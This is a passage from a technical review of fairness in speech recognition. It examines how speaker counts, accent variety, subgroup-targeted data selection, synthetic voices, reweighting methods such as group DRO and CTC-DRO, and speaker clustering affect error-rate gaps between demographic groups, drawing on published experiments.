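More speakers meant fewer errors in all three languages. In English, however, going from five speakers to ten cut the error rate by 1.4 points, while going from ten to 15 cut it by only 0.2. The large fall in Mandarin occurred in models that got 40 to 60% of characters wrong, which means they had barely learned to transcribe. With at least five hours of Mandarin, adding speakers lowered the CER only from 23.1% to 21.3%.

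Recording the same people for longer was a poor substitute for adding new speakers. In Mandarin, a model trained on ten people who recorded ten minutes each was much better than one trained on five who recorded 30 minutes each, although the ten supplied less speech in total. In English, Yong and colleagues also trained models on up to 40 hours of recordings from a single American speaker. The error rate on non-native speakers stayed near 20% however long that person had recorded. Training on fifteen Americans who recorded 20 minutes each, five hours in all, lowered it to 15.7%.

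A likely reason is that a network trained on one voice cannot separate how a word sounds from how that person sounds. The single-speaker models did keep improving on other Americans as the hours increased, so the added data widened the gap between American and non-native speakers.

These comparisons hold hours constant, but developers budget in money, and an hour from a new speaker costs more than another hour from an existing one. Suppose recruiting a person costs $20 and each transcribed hour costs $50. Five hours from five people then cost $350, and five hours from 15 people cost $550. For $550, the original five could have recorded nine hours. Longer recordings from each person also lowered the error rate in most of the multi-speaker experiments, so the better choice depends on local costs. A project like NaijaVoices, where a facilitator guides each new person, pays more per speaker than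 a website where volunteers sign up on their own.

Part of the budget must also pay for test speakers. Detecting a gap of 10 points takes about 35 speakers per group, though each needs to record only a few minutes.

The English result comes from six test speakers, one for each accent, so it is weak evidence about Hindi or Korean speakers in general. The three training runs behind each figure gave similar results in English and Spanish, but they show only how much the result varies with the training speakers and the randomness of training, not with the test speakers. None of the training sets had more than 25 speakers. A company with thousands of speakers is already far beyond the point where the English gains levelled off, and the experiments don't show whether adding more would still help.

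### Why accent variety seemed to add little

Yong and colleagues then kept the number of speakers and hours fixed and varied the number of accents. In English, they began with 20 Americans who had each recorded an hour. They replaced up to four of them, one at a time, with speakers of other accents chosen at random from Irish, British, Canadian and New Zealand English. They did the same in Spanish and Mandarin with 15 speakers. In English and Spanish, the error rate on unseen accents fell and then rose as they added accents. In Mandarin, the added accents brought no benefit. The researchers conclude that when data are scarce, training on more accents helps a system recognize unseen accents less than people had thought.

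The experiment did not test whether recording neglected accents helps, so this result is not a reason to avoid recording them. At most four of the 20 English speakers had a different accent from the rest, and all four were native speakers, whereas everyone in the test was non-native. A New Zealander's vowels don't show how a Vietnamese speaker pronounces the end of "cold", and a Canadian accent may add almost nothing to a set of American ones. Each new accent also had only one speaker, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the accent from that of the person's voice or microphone.

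For comparison, Yong and colleagues trained models on speech from other people with the test accents. The English model used the 18 remaining speakers in the test corpus, three for each accent, while the Spanish model used 15 hours of speech and the Mandarin model 11.25. The researchers treat these models' results as the best one could hope for. They show the scores only in a plot, but report that doubling the Mandarin training hours removed much of the comparison model's lead. Some of the English comparison model's advantage may come from the recordings, since its training and test speech are from the same corpus.

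The results from these comparison models are consistent with the gains other researchers got by fine-tuning on Indian and African accents of English. A developer who knows which accents the users have should therefore record those accents, from as many people as possible. The finding about variety applies when the developer doesn't know which accents future users will have. A modest budget is then probably better spent on recruiting more people than on finding one speaker of each of several rare accents.

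### Recording for the worst-served groups first

A developer may not know in advance which speakers the recognizer serves worst, especially if the trouble lies in a combination of traits. Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Data Acquisition For End-to-End Speech Model Improvement*, proposed finding these groups automatically and acquiring their speech first. For a transcription system, the procedure is as follows:

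1. Train a model on the existing data and run it on a validation set, a collection of recordings kept out of training.
2. Describe each validation recording by traits such as the speaker's gender and age, the number of words, the length of the silences and the speaking rate. Sort the numerical traits into low, medium and high.
3. List every combination of traits that covers at least 3% of the recordings, such as "women who speak fast", and compute its divergence, which is the subgroup's WER minus the WER for all recordings.
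4. If a narrower subgroup has nearly the same divergence as a broader one that contains it, keep only the broader one.
5. Acquire new recordings that match any of the few worst subgroups, add them to the training data and train again.

The first test used a simpler task than transcription, identifying which of 31 commands a person had spoken. The researchers trained on 80% of the available training recordings and held back the rest to represent speech a developer could buy. Adding 226 held-back recordings from the two worst subgroups raised accuracy from 91.6% to 96.6%, while adding all 4,606 raised it only to 93.4%. The gap between the worst subgroup's accuracy and the average fell from 70 points to 41 with the chosen recordings and to 53 with all of them.

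In *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Speech Models*, Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to transcription, using a small version of Whisper and LibriSpeech's audiobook recordings. No speaker was in both the training data and the held-back data. The results are averages over three runs:

| Recordings added to the training data | Overall WER | Gap between the worst subgroup and the average |
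|---|---|---|
| None | 8.05% | 26.1 points |
| Random selection | 7.14% | 17.7 points |
| Recordings the model had transcribed wrongly | 6.32% | 17.1 points |
| Recordings from the worst subgroups | 6.31% | 9.5 points |
| Everything held back | 6.31% | 14.7 points |

Choosing additional data by subgroup gave the same overall accuracy as adding all of it. It also reduced the relative gap between the worst subgroup and the average from 324% to 151%, compared with 233% with all the data. Selecting individual recordings that the model got wrong matched that overall accuracy but helped the worst subgroup far less. A cough or an unusual name can cause a transcription error, so these recordings may not include much speech from any one group.

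The procedure requires information about each new speaker's traits, which people may not want to give. Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Preserving Data Selection for Bias Mitigation in Speech Models*, trained a second, small network to predict whether a recording belongs to one of the difficult subgroups. The network uses the recognizer's internal representation of the audio, its alternative transcripts, and measurements such as pauses and speaking rate. The developer still needs demographic labels to find the subgroups, but not for the new recordings.

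This network selected 12,026 of the 20,803 held-back LibriSpeech recordings. Adding them gave an overall WER of 6.32%, almost the same as the 6.31% from adding all the held-back data. On the five worst subgroups, the WER was 9.3%, compared with 12.2% from adding everything. When the researchers added only 6,912 recordings, chosen for the two worst subgroups, the WER on those subgroups was 12.3%, compared with 17.5% from adding everything, but the overall WER was 7.25%. A developer who could afford only a third of the available speech would therefore have to accept more errors overall to reduce errors for the worst-served speakers.

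Including the 8,777 recordings left out adds three points to the WER of the worst subgroups. It only reduces the chosen recordings from 12.6% to 11.6% of the training set, which seems too small a change to have that effect. The difference in WER is larger than the variation between runs, so chance in training is an unlikely cause, but the result needs repeating on another corpus. The two papers also give different figures for how much data the method needs. The first transcription study reports adding 6,715 recordings, but its overall error rates match those that the privacy study reports for 12,026. The larger number is probably right.

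The procedure can find only groups that are already present in reasonable numbers, and Koudounas and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss severely underrepresented ones. With a threshold of 3%, it would never examine Scottish speakers in Common Voice, who supply 2.6% of the English clips, or West Indian speakers, who supply less than 0.1%. In LibriSpeech, where accent was not among the traits considered, the worst subgroups it found were mostly defined by manner of speaking, such as short, fast recordings with little silence, or short recordings of women with many pauses. A developer would need a test set with enough speakers of each accent before the procedure could reveal which accents to record.

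Developers can also use the list of subgroups without acquiring more speech. Koudounas and colleagues gave existing recordings from the worst-performing subgroups more influence on the loss and obtained an overall WER of 5.7% and a gap of 9.1 points.

### Choosing sentences and recordings within a group

After choosing which group to record, a developer can get more from the same budget by choosing carefully what the speakers read. Lin and colleagues describe a 2021 method that predicts which sentences a recognizer will transcribe least accurately for a particular accented speaker, and selects those for the speaker to read. A person who can spare only 20 minutes then spends little of that time on words the system already recognizes.

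Other methods help when a company has plenty of audio but can afford to transcribe only some of it. DITTO starts with a few examples of the target accents and selects similar recordings, balancing the number for each accent. A 2012 study selected recordings that resembled the target accent and for which the recognizer's output was uncertain. This method needed far less transcription to reach a given WER than selecting by uncertainty alone, perhaps because noise and mumbling also make the output uncertain. A 2024 study used an accent classifier to find Indian-accented speech in a large unlabelled collection, and fine-tuning on that speech lowered the WER for Indian speakers.

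These methods are cheap because the speech has already been recorded, but they can find only the people who were recorded and the kinds of speech they used at the time. Recordings from Google's own users, for example, contained little natural African American English.

### New voices for an existing accent

Software can also produce artificial speech for training. One approach keeps a speaker's accent and changes the voice, which in effect adds speakers without recruiting anyone. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried this in Dutch in *Mitigating bias against non-native accents*.

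Their baseline recognizer had trained on 380 hours of native speech. They first added 36 hours of real recordings from the JASMIN-CGN corpus, 14 from non-native speakers and 22 from native ones. They then converted the non-native recordings into the voices of people from an English corpus, which gave another 23 hours. For comparison, they also made copies of the non-native recordings that were 10% slower and 10% faster. These are the WERs on read speech:

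| Training data | Native speakers | Non-native speakers | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 380 hours of native speech | 24.9% | 53.7% | 28.8 points | 116% |
| Plus 36 hours of real recordings | 5.4% | 21.2% | 15.8 points | 294% |
| The same, plus converted voices | 4.9% | 18.8% | 14.0 points | 286% |
| The same, plus changed speeds instead | 5.0% | 18.8% | 13.8 points | 277% |
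| The same, plus both | 4.8% | 18.4% | 13.6 points | 284% |

The real recordings removed 32.5 points from the non-native error rate, and the converted ones only 2.3 more. Changing the speed, which takes one command, helped just as much. Similarly, in the Dutch experiment on children's speech, raising the pitch of teenagers' recordings worked better than converting their voices. When Zhang and colleagues left out the 380 hours and trained on JASMIN-CGN alone, the average WER was 56.7%. Converted voices lowered it to 46.4%, changed speeds to 35.9% and both together to 31.6%. Conversion can be useful when there is very little real speech, but a developer should try changing the speed first.

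Adding the real recordings more than doubled the relative gap on read speech, because recognition improved even more for the native speakers in the test than for the non-native ones. Most of the added speech was native, and the model may also have learned the corpus's reading passages. When people talked to a machine instead of reading, the real recordings narrowed the absolute gap from 29.5 to 16.4 points and the relative gap from 96% to 81%. Converted voices narrowed them further, to 13.5 points and 65%.

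In the same study, training on the old and new speech together left the WER on broadcast news almost unchanged, at 9.8%. Fine-tuning the baseline on only the 36 new hours raised that WER to 30.9% and helped non-native readers hardly any more than the combined training did. New recordings are therefore much more useful when the developer can still train on the old data too.

### New accents for existing voices

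The opposite approach keeps the voice and changes the accent. If it worked well, developers could convert American audiobooks into any accent and would hardly need to recruit speakers. In *Synthetic Cross-accent Data Augmentation for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Klumpp, Chitkara and colleagues (2023) built a converter for seven accents and produced 53 hours of speech in each. They trained two recognizers on a mixture of 80% real American speech and 20% synthetic speech. One had been trained from scratch on 960 hours of transcribed LibriSpeech, and the other had been pretrained on the same audio without transcripts, then fine-tuned on 100 transcribed hours.

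The table gives their WERs on real recordings. "Matching accent" means that the training data included only the synthetic accent named at the top of the column. The last column covers European accents in recordings of the European Parliament. The converter had not produced most of these accents.

| Recognizer and synthetic speech | Arabic | Hindi | Mandarin | European |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, none | 24.7% | 23.5% | 33.9% | 37.9% |
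| From scratch, matching accent | 23.4% | 22.0% | 32.7% | – |
| From scratch, all seven accents | 23.4% | 22.4% | 32.2% | 37.6% |
| Pretrained, none | 26.9% | 26.9% | 34.2% | 43.4% |
| Pretrained, matching accent | 31.2% | 26.4% | 37.5% | – |
| Pretrained, all seven accents | 29.4% | 28.0% | 37.3% | 43.1% |

For the recognizer trained from scratch, each synthetic accent lowered the error rate on the real version of that accent by 1.2 to 1.5 points but had almost no effect on the other two. Even all seven together barely helped with the European accents. The pretrained recognizer became worse in most cases. Its error rate on Arabic-accented speech rose by more than four points after training on synthetic Arabic accents. Klumpp and colleagues suggest that this happened because its pretraining had included only native speech. They report no repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences may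 be due to chance.

The synthetic accents also did little to make accuracy more equal across accents. Adding all seven lowered the first recognizer's WER on clean American audiobooks from 4.1% to 3.8%. The absolute gap between the audiobooks and each of the three accents narrowed by about one percentage point, but the relative gap grew slightly for all three, for example from 473% to 489% for Hindi. Differences in vocabulary, recording conditions and accent all contribute to these very large gaps.

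Even the small gains may overstate the benefit of synthetic accents, because the converter was trained on the corpus that supplied the three accent tests. It could have reproduced other features of those recordings along with the accents.

Voice generators have improved since these experiments, but more recent evidence does not suggest that they can replace recruiting speakers. In 2026, sentences in cloned children's voices gave about 30% of the benefit of real recordings. Lin and colleagues warn that synthetic speech can contain artefacts that no real speaker produces, and that voice conversion often changes rhythm and speed as well as the intended trait. They also point out that people who agreed to be recorded have usually not agreed to have their voices given another accent, age or gender.

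An accent converter also needs varied speakers in its training data. Klumpp and colleagues tried to learn a numerical description of each accent from recordings, so that a converter might later imitate accents it had not trained on. The descriptions grouped the recordings largely by speaker, because most of the accents had only four speakers, each with a lot of audio. Two accents had additional sources, but for the rest, four people were too few to distinguish the accent from individual habits. Generating more hours from the same four people would not solve this, so a developer who wants a convincing synthetic accent first has to recruit more people who speak with that accent.

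## Imbalance in the training mix

A group can be present in a corpus and still have almost no influence on the recognizer. Training lowers the average loss over all the recordings, so a group's influence depends on its share of them. If p_g is the share of training recordings that come from group g, and L_g is the average loss on those recordings, training minimizes

L = Σ p_g L_g

Suppose a group supplies 0.8% of the recordings, and a change to the network would lower that group's loss by 0.1 and raise everyone else's by 0.001. The average loss would rise by about 0.0002 (0.008 × (−0.1) + 0.992 × 0.001), so training would push the network away from this change, even though it would help the group a hundred times as much per recording as it would hurt the others. If the group supplied 8% of the recordings, the same change would lower the average loss by about 0.007, and training would push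 the network towards it.

The group's recordings also appear rarely during training. A training program updates the network after each batch, a small random sample of recordings. With 100 recordings in a batch, about 45% of batches contain none from a group that makes up 0.8% of the data.

### Oversampling and its costs

A developer can change the shares without recording anyone. Downsampling discards recordings from the larger groups, while oversampling draws the scarce group's recordings more often. *Large-Scale Multilingual Speech Recognition with a Streaming End-to-End Model* (2019) describes oversampling as a way to even out the batches when some languages have far more data than others. One widely used formula raises each share to a power *a* between 0 and 1, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

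q_g = p_g^a / Σ p_h^a

With a power of 0.5, a share of 0.8% becomes √0.008 = 0.089 and the remaining 99.2% becomes √0.992 = 0.996. Dividing 0.089 by the sum of the two gives a new share of 8.2%.

| Power | Scarce group's share of training | How often one of its recordings comes up, compared with one from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | Equally often |
| 0.7 | 3.3% | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 8.2% | 11 times |
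| 0.3 | 19.1% | 29 times |
| 0 | 50% | 124 times |

The result also depends on how the developer divides everyone else into groups. If the other 99.2% consists of ten equal groups instead of one, a power of 0.5 raises the scarce group's share to only 2.8%.

Both methods have drawbacks. In a corpus of 1,000 hours, 8 of them from the scarce group, raising that group's share to 8.2% by downsampling would discard about 900 hours. Oversampling keeps everything, but if 20 people recorded those 8 hours, the network still learns from only 20 people. It can lower its loss by memorizing their habits and sentences, which doesn't help it recognize the rest of the group. Lin and colleagues warn of this overfitting, and *What shall we do with an hour of data?* (2021), a study of small Common Voice languages, found it when one speaker supplied a large amount of the data. In Yong and colleagues' experiments,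 even new recordings from the same people were a poor substitute for new speakers, and repeating existing recordings adds less than making new ones.

Multiplying the scarce group's loss by a fixed number has the same average effect as drawing its recordings more often, and the same drawback.

### Amazon's experiment with a group's share

Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, tested the effect of increasing a group's share of the training data, using recordings from Amazon's voice assistant. They did not know the speakers' demographics, so they used ZIP codes. For each of several census categories, they selected the ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents belonged to that category. They then chose the category with the lowest recognizer confidence scores, which they do not name. Its 431 ZIP codes, out of 41,696, supplied 0.8% of the training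 data. On a test set with 2 hours of speech from these ZIP codes and 31 hours from all the others, the relative gap in WER between the two groups was 56.3%.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first added recordings from the worst-served ZIP codes, with transcripts made by a more accurate recognizer, until the group's share reached 9.0%. They call this oversampling, but the recordings were new, so it avoided the drawbacks of repeating data. The second gave the network two extra input numbers indicating whether the speaker's ZIP code was in the worst-served group, without adding data.

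| Version | Group's share of training | Relative gap | Change in the group's WER | Change in everyone else's WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8% | 56.3% | – | – |
| More recordings | 9.0% | 46.2% | −5.0% | +1.6% |
| Group given as an input | 0.8% | 38.5% | −10.0% | +1.6% |
| Both | 9.0% | 40.0% | −9.0% | +1.6% |

Multiplying the group's share of the training data by 11 removed only a twentieth of its errors, while adding the two input numbers that identify the group removed a tenth. A network that receives the group as an input can interpret the same sound differently for different groups, so it relies less on compromises between them, which disadvantage a group with a small share of the data. The drawback is that the product needs to be told where each user lives.

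Dheram and colleagues expected the two remedies to work better together. They suspect ZIP code is too crude a guide to how people speak. When they trained a classifier to recognize the group by sound, it assigned only 40% of the added recordings to the group. Most of the extra speech may therefore have lacked the features the recognizer had trouble with. The difference between 38.5% and 40.0% could also be due to chance, since the researchers report neither confidence intervals nor the number of people who supplied the two hours of test speech.

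The gap narrowed partly because results got worse for everyone else. Without that loss, the added recordings would have lowered the gap to 48.5%, not 46.2%. Dheram and colleagues consider the loss insignificant, and it may be. The published percentages all fit error rates, on some common scale, of 10.0 for the worst-served ZIP codes and 6.4 for the others, with the second rising to 6.5. If those are the underlying figures, the loss is one step in the last digit, so its true size could be anywhere from almost nothing to 3%. But the other ZIP codes account for over 99% of the speech, so if the loss really is 1.6%, the version with group inputs makes about 13 additional errors there for every error it removes in the worst-served ZIP codes.

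Human transcribers had trouble with this group too. Three people independently transcribed each test recording, and all three versions differed for 26.2% of recordings from the worst-served ZIP codes, compared with 16.9% of the others. The paper estimates that two randomly chosen transcribers would disagree on 37.3% and 27.6% of recordings, respectively. These estimates are too low because, when one transcriber differs from two who agree, the paper counts one disagreeing pair instead of two. The correct rates are 48.5% and 38.4%.

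The researchers suggest that transcribers, like the recognizer, may have encountered too little of this group's speech. When a reference transcript is wrong, a correct output counts as an error, so some of the measured gap may come from transcription mistakes. Changing the mix of training data would not remove that part of the gap.

### Equal shares and unequal errors

If a recognizer were less accurate for one group only because that group was scarce in the training data, equal shares would close the gap. Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2021) tested this idea on LibriSpeech in *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data*. They made three training sets of 3,816 recorded books each, with women reading 30%, 50% or 70% of the books, and two smaller sets of 2,671 books each, one read only by men and the other only by women. They trained a recognizer from scratch on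 each set and tested it on 87 books read by 40 other people.

| Books read by women | Women's WER | Men's WER | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.7% | 9.1% | 5.6 points | 61% |
| 30% | 10.9% | 8.3% | 2.6 points | 31% |
| 50% | 11.0% | 9.1% | 1.9 points | 21% |
| 70% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 1.3 points | 16% |
| 100% | 10.9% | 12.7% | 1.8 points (men higher) | 17% (men higher) |

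The gap in error rates between women and men narrowed as women's share of the training data grew, so representation mattered. The recognizer still made more errors on women even when women had read 70% of the books. Garnerin and colleagues note that this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but that does not show that the error rates were equal.

Which speakers were in the training set mattered at least as much as the share of women. The researchers made two more sets with equal numbers of books read by women and men, chosen at random each time. The overall WER was 9.31% with one set and 7.65% with the other. Raising women's share from 30% to 70% had lowered it only from 9.7% to 9.0%.

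The earlier comparisons of men and women on LibriSpeech suggested that this test set may happen to include some women who are hard to transcribe, and that the corpus's other test set may include some men who are. In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) used the other set to test 11 versions of a small Whisper model, each fine-tuned on a different mix of men's and women's speech, from all men to all women. Nine of the 11 made more errors on men than on women, including three of the five trained mostly on men's speech.

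They found no steady relationship between the share of women in the training mix and the gap in error rates between women and men. The version of Whisper fine-tuned on no women's speech had the most equal error rates, 8.48% for women and 8.42% for men. They suggest that 60 to 70% women gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness. However, the overall WER was 7.58% at 70% women and 9.91% at 80%, and such a small change in the mix is unlikely to have caused such a large difference. They report only one result per ratio, so the best of the 11 results may be due to chance. Whisper's original training had also included many women, so changing the fine-tuning mix altered only a small part of its total training data.

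Pretraining can also leave unequal results in other tasks. *Balanced Fine-Tuning Is Not Enough* reports that pretrained models still performed unevenly across groups after fine-tuning on balanced data. Those models classified speakers rather than transcribing speech, so the result is only indirect evidence about word errors.

Another reason is that pronunciation varies more in some groups than in others. If speakers in one group pronounce a word in two ways and speakers in another pronounce it in ten, equal hours give the network five times as many examples of each pronunciation from the first group. In *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) examined how pretrained recognizers represent individual speech sounds, distinguishing random scatter in these representations from a consistent shift in one direction. The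 unfairness they found looked mainly like scatter. A training method intended to remove speaker information from the network's later layers did not reduce this unfairness, as one would expect if there was little consistent shift to remove.

Some speech is also harder to transcribe for reasons that more data cannot fix, or fixes only slowly. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained model on exactly one hour of transcribed speech in each of six languages. Its character error rate (CER) averaged 26.0%, but was 90.0% for Japanese. Differences in writing systems contribute to that gap, and the gap between accents of a single language would probably be much smaller.

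Balancing can still help. A second study by ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn't a One-Size-Fits-All*, fine-tuned Whisper on Fair-Speech in four ways and tested each version on that corpus and three others. The method that gave the fairest results on Fair-Speech gave the least fair results on the other corpora, while the benefits of demographic balancing carried over more consistently.

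### Grouping voices without demographic labels

Balancing requires knowing each speaker's group, and most large training collections do not record this. A developer can instead group speakers by how their voices sound. A network that has learned to tell voices apart turns each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar voices. K-means then sorts the embeddings into K clusters. It starts with K centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats these last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

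Dheram and colleagues sorted speakers into 50 clusters this way and ranked the clusters by the recognizer's confidence. The lowest-ranked tenth, which covered 10% of speakers, had a WER 65.0% higher than everyone else's. Using ZIP codes, they had found a gap of 41.7% for only 0.8% of speakers, with the same recognizer but different test recordings. Taking the worst tenth of any ranking tends to produce a large gap, but the researchers had also chosen the ZIP codes for their poor results. They did not train on the clusters or find out who was in them.

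At Meta, Veliche and Fung (2023), in *Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition Through Unsupervised Clustering*, did use clusters in training. They divided 22,000 hours of Facebook videos into ten-second pieces, sorted the pieces into 50 clusters and gave the network each piece's cluster number as an extra input. For a tenth of the examples, they replaced the number with "unknown". In use, the input is always "unknown", so the product never has to analyse who is speaking. These are the results before and after adding the clusters:

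| Test | Groups | Higher WER | Lower WER | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice commands | Black and white speakers | 8.65% → 8.31% | 6.15% → 5.79% | 41% → 44% |
| Voice commands | Men and women | 8.45% → 8.21% | 6.42% → 6.02% | 32% → 36% |
| Casual Conversations | Men and women | 17.54% → 15.58% | 10.94% → 10.75% | 60% → 45% |

The method lowered WER for every group, an advantage over methods that improve recognition for one group but worsen it for another. However, it did not reliably narrow the gaps between groups. The gap between Black and white speakers did not narrow, and the gap between men and women narrowed on one test and widened on the other. WER for non-native speakers fell by less than 1%.

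A more recent approach leaves the recognizer unchanged and adds a small correction for each cluster. Herron, Colagrande and colleagues (2026), in *How to get the best and fairest performance*, used smart speaker commands from 1,038 people. For each cluster, they learned one list of numbers per layer of the network, which the software adds to the network's internal values while it transcribes. They compared corrections trained on different sets of people. These are the average CERs for the small version of Whisper:

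| Correction trained on | CER |
|---|---|
| No correction | 3.87% |
| The same speaker | 2.92% |
| The whole dataset | 2.89% |
| Speakers with the same dialect label | 2.82% |
| Speakers of the same gender | 2.79% |
| Similar voices (100 clusters) | 2.65% |

Clusters worked at least as well as demographic labels, and better than a speaker's own few recordings, but about four fifths of the gain came from adapting to the dataset as a whole. The spread of error rates between groups also shrank for nearly every trait and model. However, this spread was measured by standard deviation, which shrinks even when every group's error rate falls in the same proportion. Grouping by first language worked best on a second dataset, which had only 24 speakers, too few to form useful clusters.

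Just Train Twice, another label-free method, does not use groups at all. As Lin and colleagues describe it, a developer trains a model, finds the training examples it gets wrong, repeats them several times in the data and trains again. If the first model does badly on some group, that group's share of the data grows automatically. The speech experiments they cite tested emotion recognition, not speech recognition.

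Just Train Twice is riskier for transcription, because a recognizer also appears to fail on a recording whose transcript is wrong. The method would repeat many of these recordings, which filters like Alibaba's remove. Koudounas and colleagues' results also suggest that choosing recordings by the model's errors helps the worst subgroup much less than choosing them by subgroup.

### Training for the worst-served group

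Oversampling fixes the shares before training starts. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) adjusts them during training, giving more weight to whichever groups have the highest loss. In place of the fixed shares p_g, it uses weights q_g that add up to 1, and looks for the network settings θ that do best under the least favourable weights:

min over θ of max over q of Σ q_g L_g(θ)

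In practice, the program multiplies each group's weight by e^(ηL_g) after each round, where η is a small constant, and then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 2 and 1, and η is 0.1. After 50 rounds, the first group has over 99% of the weight, and the second contributes almost nothing to training.

This is reasonable if the first group's loss is high because the network recognizes its speech poorly. But Bartelds and colleagues point out that speech losses are not directly comparable between groups. They used a common loss called CTC, which is based on the total probability of all the ways to line up a transcript with the audio and tends to be higher for long recordings. Group DRO gave Spanish a large weight because its recordings were long, although Spanish was among the best recognized languages.

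CTC-DRO makes two changes. It compares the groups' losses on batches with about the same total length of audio, and it replaces L_g in the weight update with L_g / (q_g + α), so a group's weight grows more slowly once it is large. The weights then settle where q_g + α is proportional to the group's loss. For example, if two groups have losses of 2 and 1 and α = 0.1, their weights settle at 70% and 30%.

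Bartelds and colleagues compared the methods in 14 settings, using different sets of six languages, two pretrained models and different amounts of data. Plain group DRO raised the average error rate in all 14 settings and the worst language's error rate in seven. CTC-DRO lowered the worst language's error rate in all 14 and the average in all but one, where the average rose from 17.0% to 17.7%.

The largest improvement was for Cantonese, where the CER fell from 97.2% to 51.4%. Cantonese also shows how much harm an imbalance can do. Ordinary training on one hour of speech per language had given it a CER of 68.8%. Adding the rest of the available speech, which was spread unevenly over the six languages, raised the rate by 28 points to 97.2%.

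Results for accents are less encouraging. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (Swain, Maji et al., 2025) compares three ways of fine-tuning Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T on conversations in 26 accents of English. These are ordinary fine-tuning, group DRO, and a combined loss that adds the average loss to the worst group's loss, along with small penalties for overconfident predictions and for patterns that hold only in some groups. Each cell gives the average WER over the accents, then the difference between the best and worst accents in points.

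| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 26.7% / 30.1 | 33.3% / 37.6 | 24.1% / 30.8 |
| Whisper medium | 31.8% / 47.6 | 38.2% / 48.3 | 28.2% / 35.3 |
| Whisper small | 32.9% / 39.4 | 38.3% / 41.9 | 30.3% / 45.1 |
| SeamlessM4T large | 29.4% / 43.3 | 28.1% / 36.0 | 27.1% / 37.6 |
| SeamlessM4T medium | 40.5% / 50.8 | 26.8% / 38.2 | 29.0% / 29.0 |

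Group DRO raised the average error rate for these three versions of Whisper and widened the gap between the best and worst accents, which it was supposed to narrow. It improved both measures for SeamlessM4T. The combined loss lowered the average error rate for all seven models in the study but narrowed the gap for only three. It also made SeamlessM4T less accurate for speakers with Urdu and Indian accents.

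The corpus has only 40 hours of speech, or about an hour and a half per accent. An accent may therefore be the worst recognized at some point in training because of one speaker with an unusual voice or a poor microphone, and giving that speaker more weight does little for others with the same accent. The difference between the best and worst recognized accents is also unreliable, because it depends only on the two most extreme of 26 small groups.

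*Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) applies group DRO during pretraining, before the model learns from any transcripts. To try to keep the weights from concentrating on a few groups, it subtracts a penalty when they depart from equality. The best weights under this penalty are proportional to e^(L_g/λ), where L_g is group g's loss and λ sets the penalty's strength. For two groups with losses of 2 and 1, a λ of 1 gives weights of 73% and 27%, while a λ of 0.1 gives the first group almost all the weight.

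A very strong penalty gives every group equal weight rather than restoring the original shares, so a group with 0.8% of the recordings would count for half of a two-group mix. If only 20 people made those recordings, the developer faces the same overfitting that limits ordinary oversampling.

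## Gaps that remain after varied training

Internet video includes many more kinds of speech than audiobooks do. If unequal error rates were mainly caused by voices missing from the training data, a recognizer trained on millions of hours of video should have much smaller gaps than one trained on audiobooks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made this comparison at Facebook, now Meta, in *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition: Casual Conversations Dataset Transcriptions*.

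Casual Conversations is a corpus of more than 45,000 videos, each about a minute long, in which 3,011 paid adults in the United States talk about various topics. Participants reported their own age and gender, and annotators judged their apparent skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The test used 573 hours of audio, excluding the interviewers' speech.

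### From audiobooks to two million hours of video

One of the four recognizers was trained on LibriSpeech, 960 hours of audiobooks, and another on 14,000 hours of transcribed social media video. The other two were trained on more than two million hours of video, most of it transcribed by other recognizers. One of these two was much larger, with a billion parameters. The skin-type columns compare the skin types with the lowest and highest WER.

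| Training data | Overall WER | Women | Men | Gender gap | Lowest and highest skin type | Skin-type gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, 960 hours | 34.3% | 31.8% | 37.1% | 5.3 points, 16% | 27.5% (I), 37.5% (V) | 10.0 points, 37% |
| Video, 14,000 hours | 13.9% | 11.9% | 16.3% | 4.4 points, 37% | 11.2% (I), 15.0% (V) | 3.8 points, 34% |
| Video, over 2 million hours | 9.8% | 8.5% | 11.3% | 2.8 points, 32% | 7.8% (I), 10.4% (III) | 2.6 points, 33% |
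| The same, larger model | 8.6% | 7.5% | 9.9% | 2.4 points, 33% | 6.9% (I), 9.0% (III) | 2.1 points, 30% |

Between the first row and the last, the WER fell by 76% for women and 73% for men. The absolute gap more than halved, but the relative gap doubled. Nearly all of that increase came when the training data changed from audiobooks to video. The audiobook model made many errors on casual speech from both women and men, and these shared errors made the relative gap smaller. Once the training speech resembled the test speech, the relative gap stayed between 32% and 37%.

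The gender gap was statistically significant for all four models when the researchers resampled by speaker, but they did not break the results down by gender and skin type together. On Fair-Speech, the average gender gap disappeared when Herron and colleagues compared men and women who shared their other recorded traits, so other differences between the men and women could be contributing to the gap here too.

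The published skin-type gap hardly changes in relative terms. However, it always uses type I as the lower group, and type I supplied only 22 of the 573 hours. Among types II to VI, the largest relative gap fell from 21% with audiobook training to 15%, 12% and finally 8%. More varied training may well have helped, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest, but the models also differ in design and size.

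### Fine-tuning on the same corpus

The researchers next fine-tuned two of the video models on 248 hours of Casual Conversations and tested them on another part of it.

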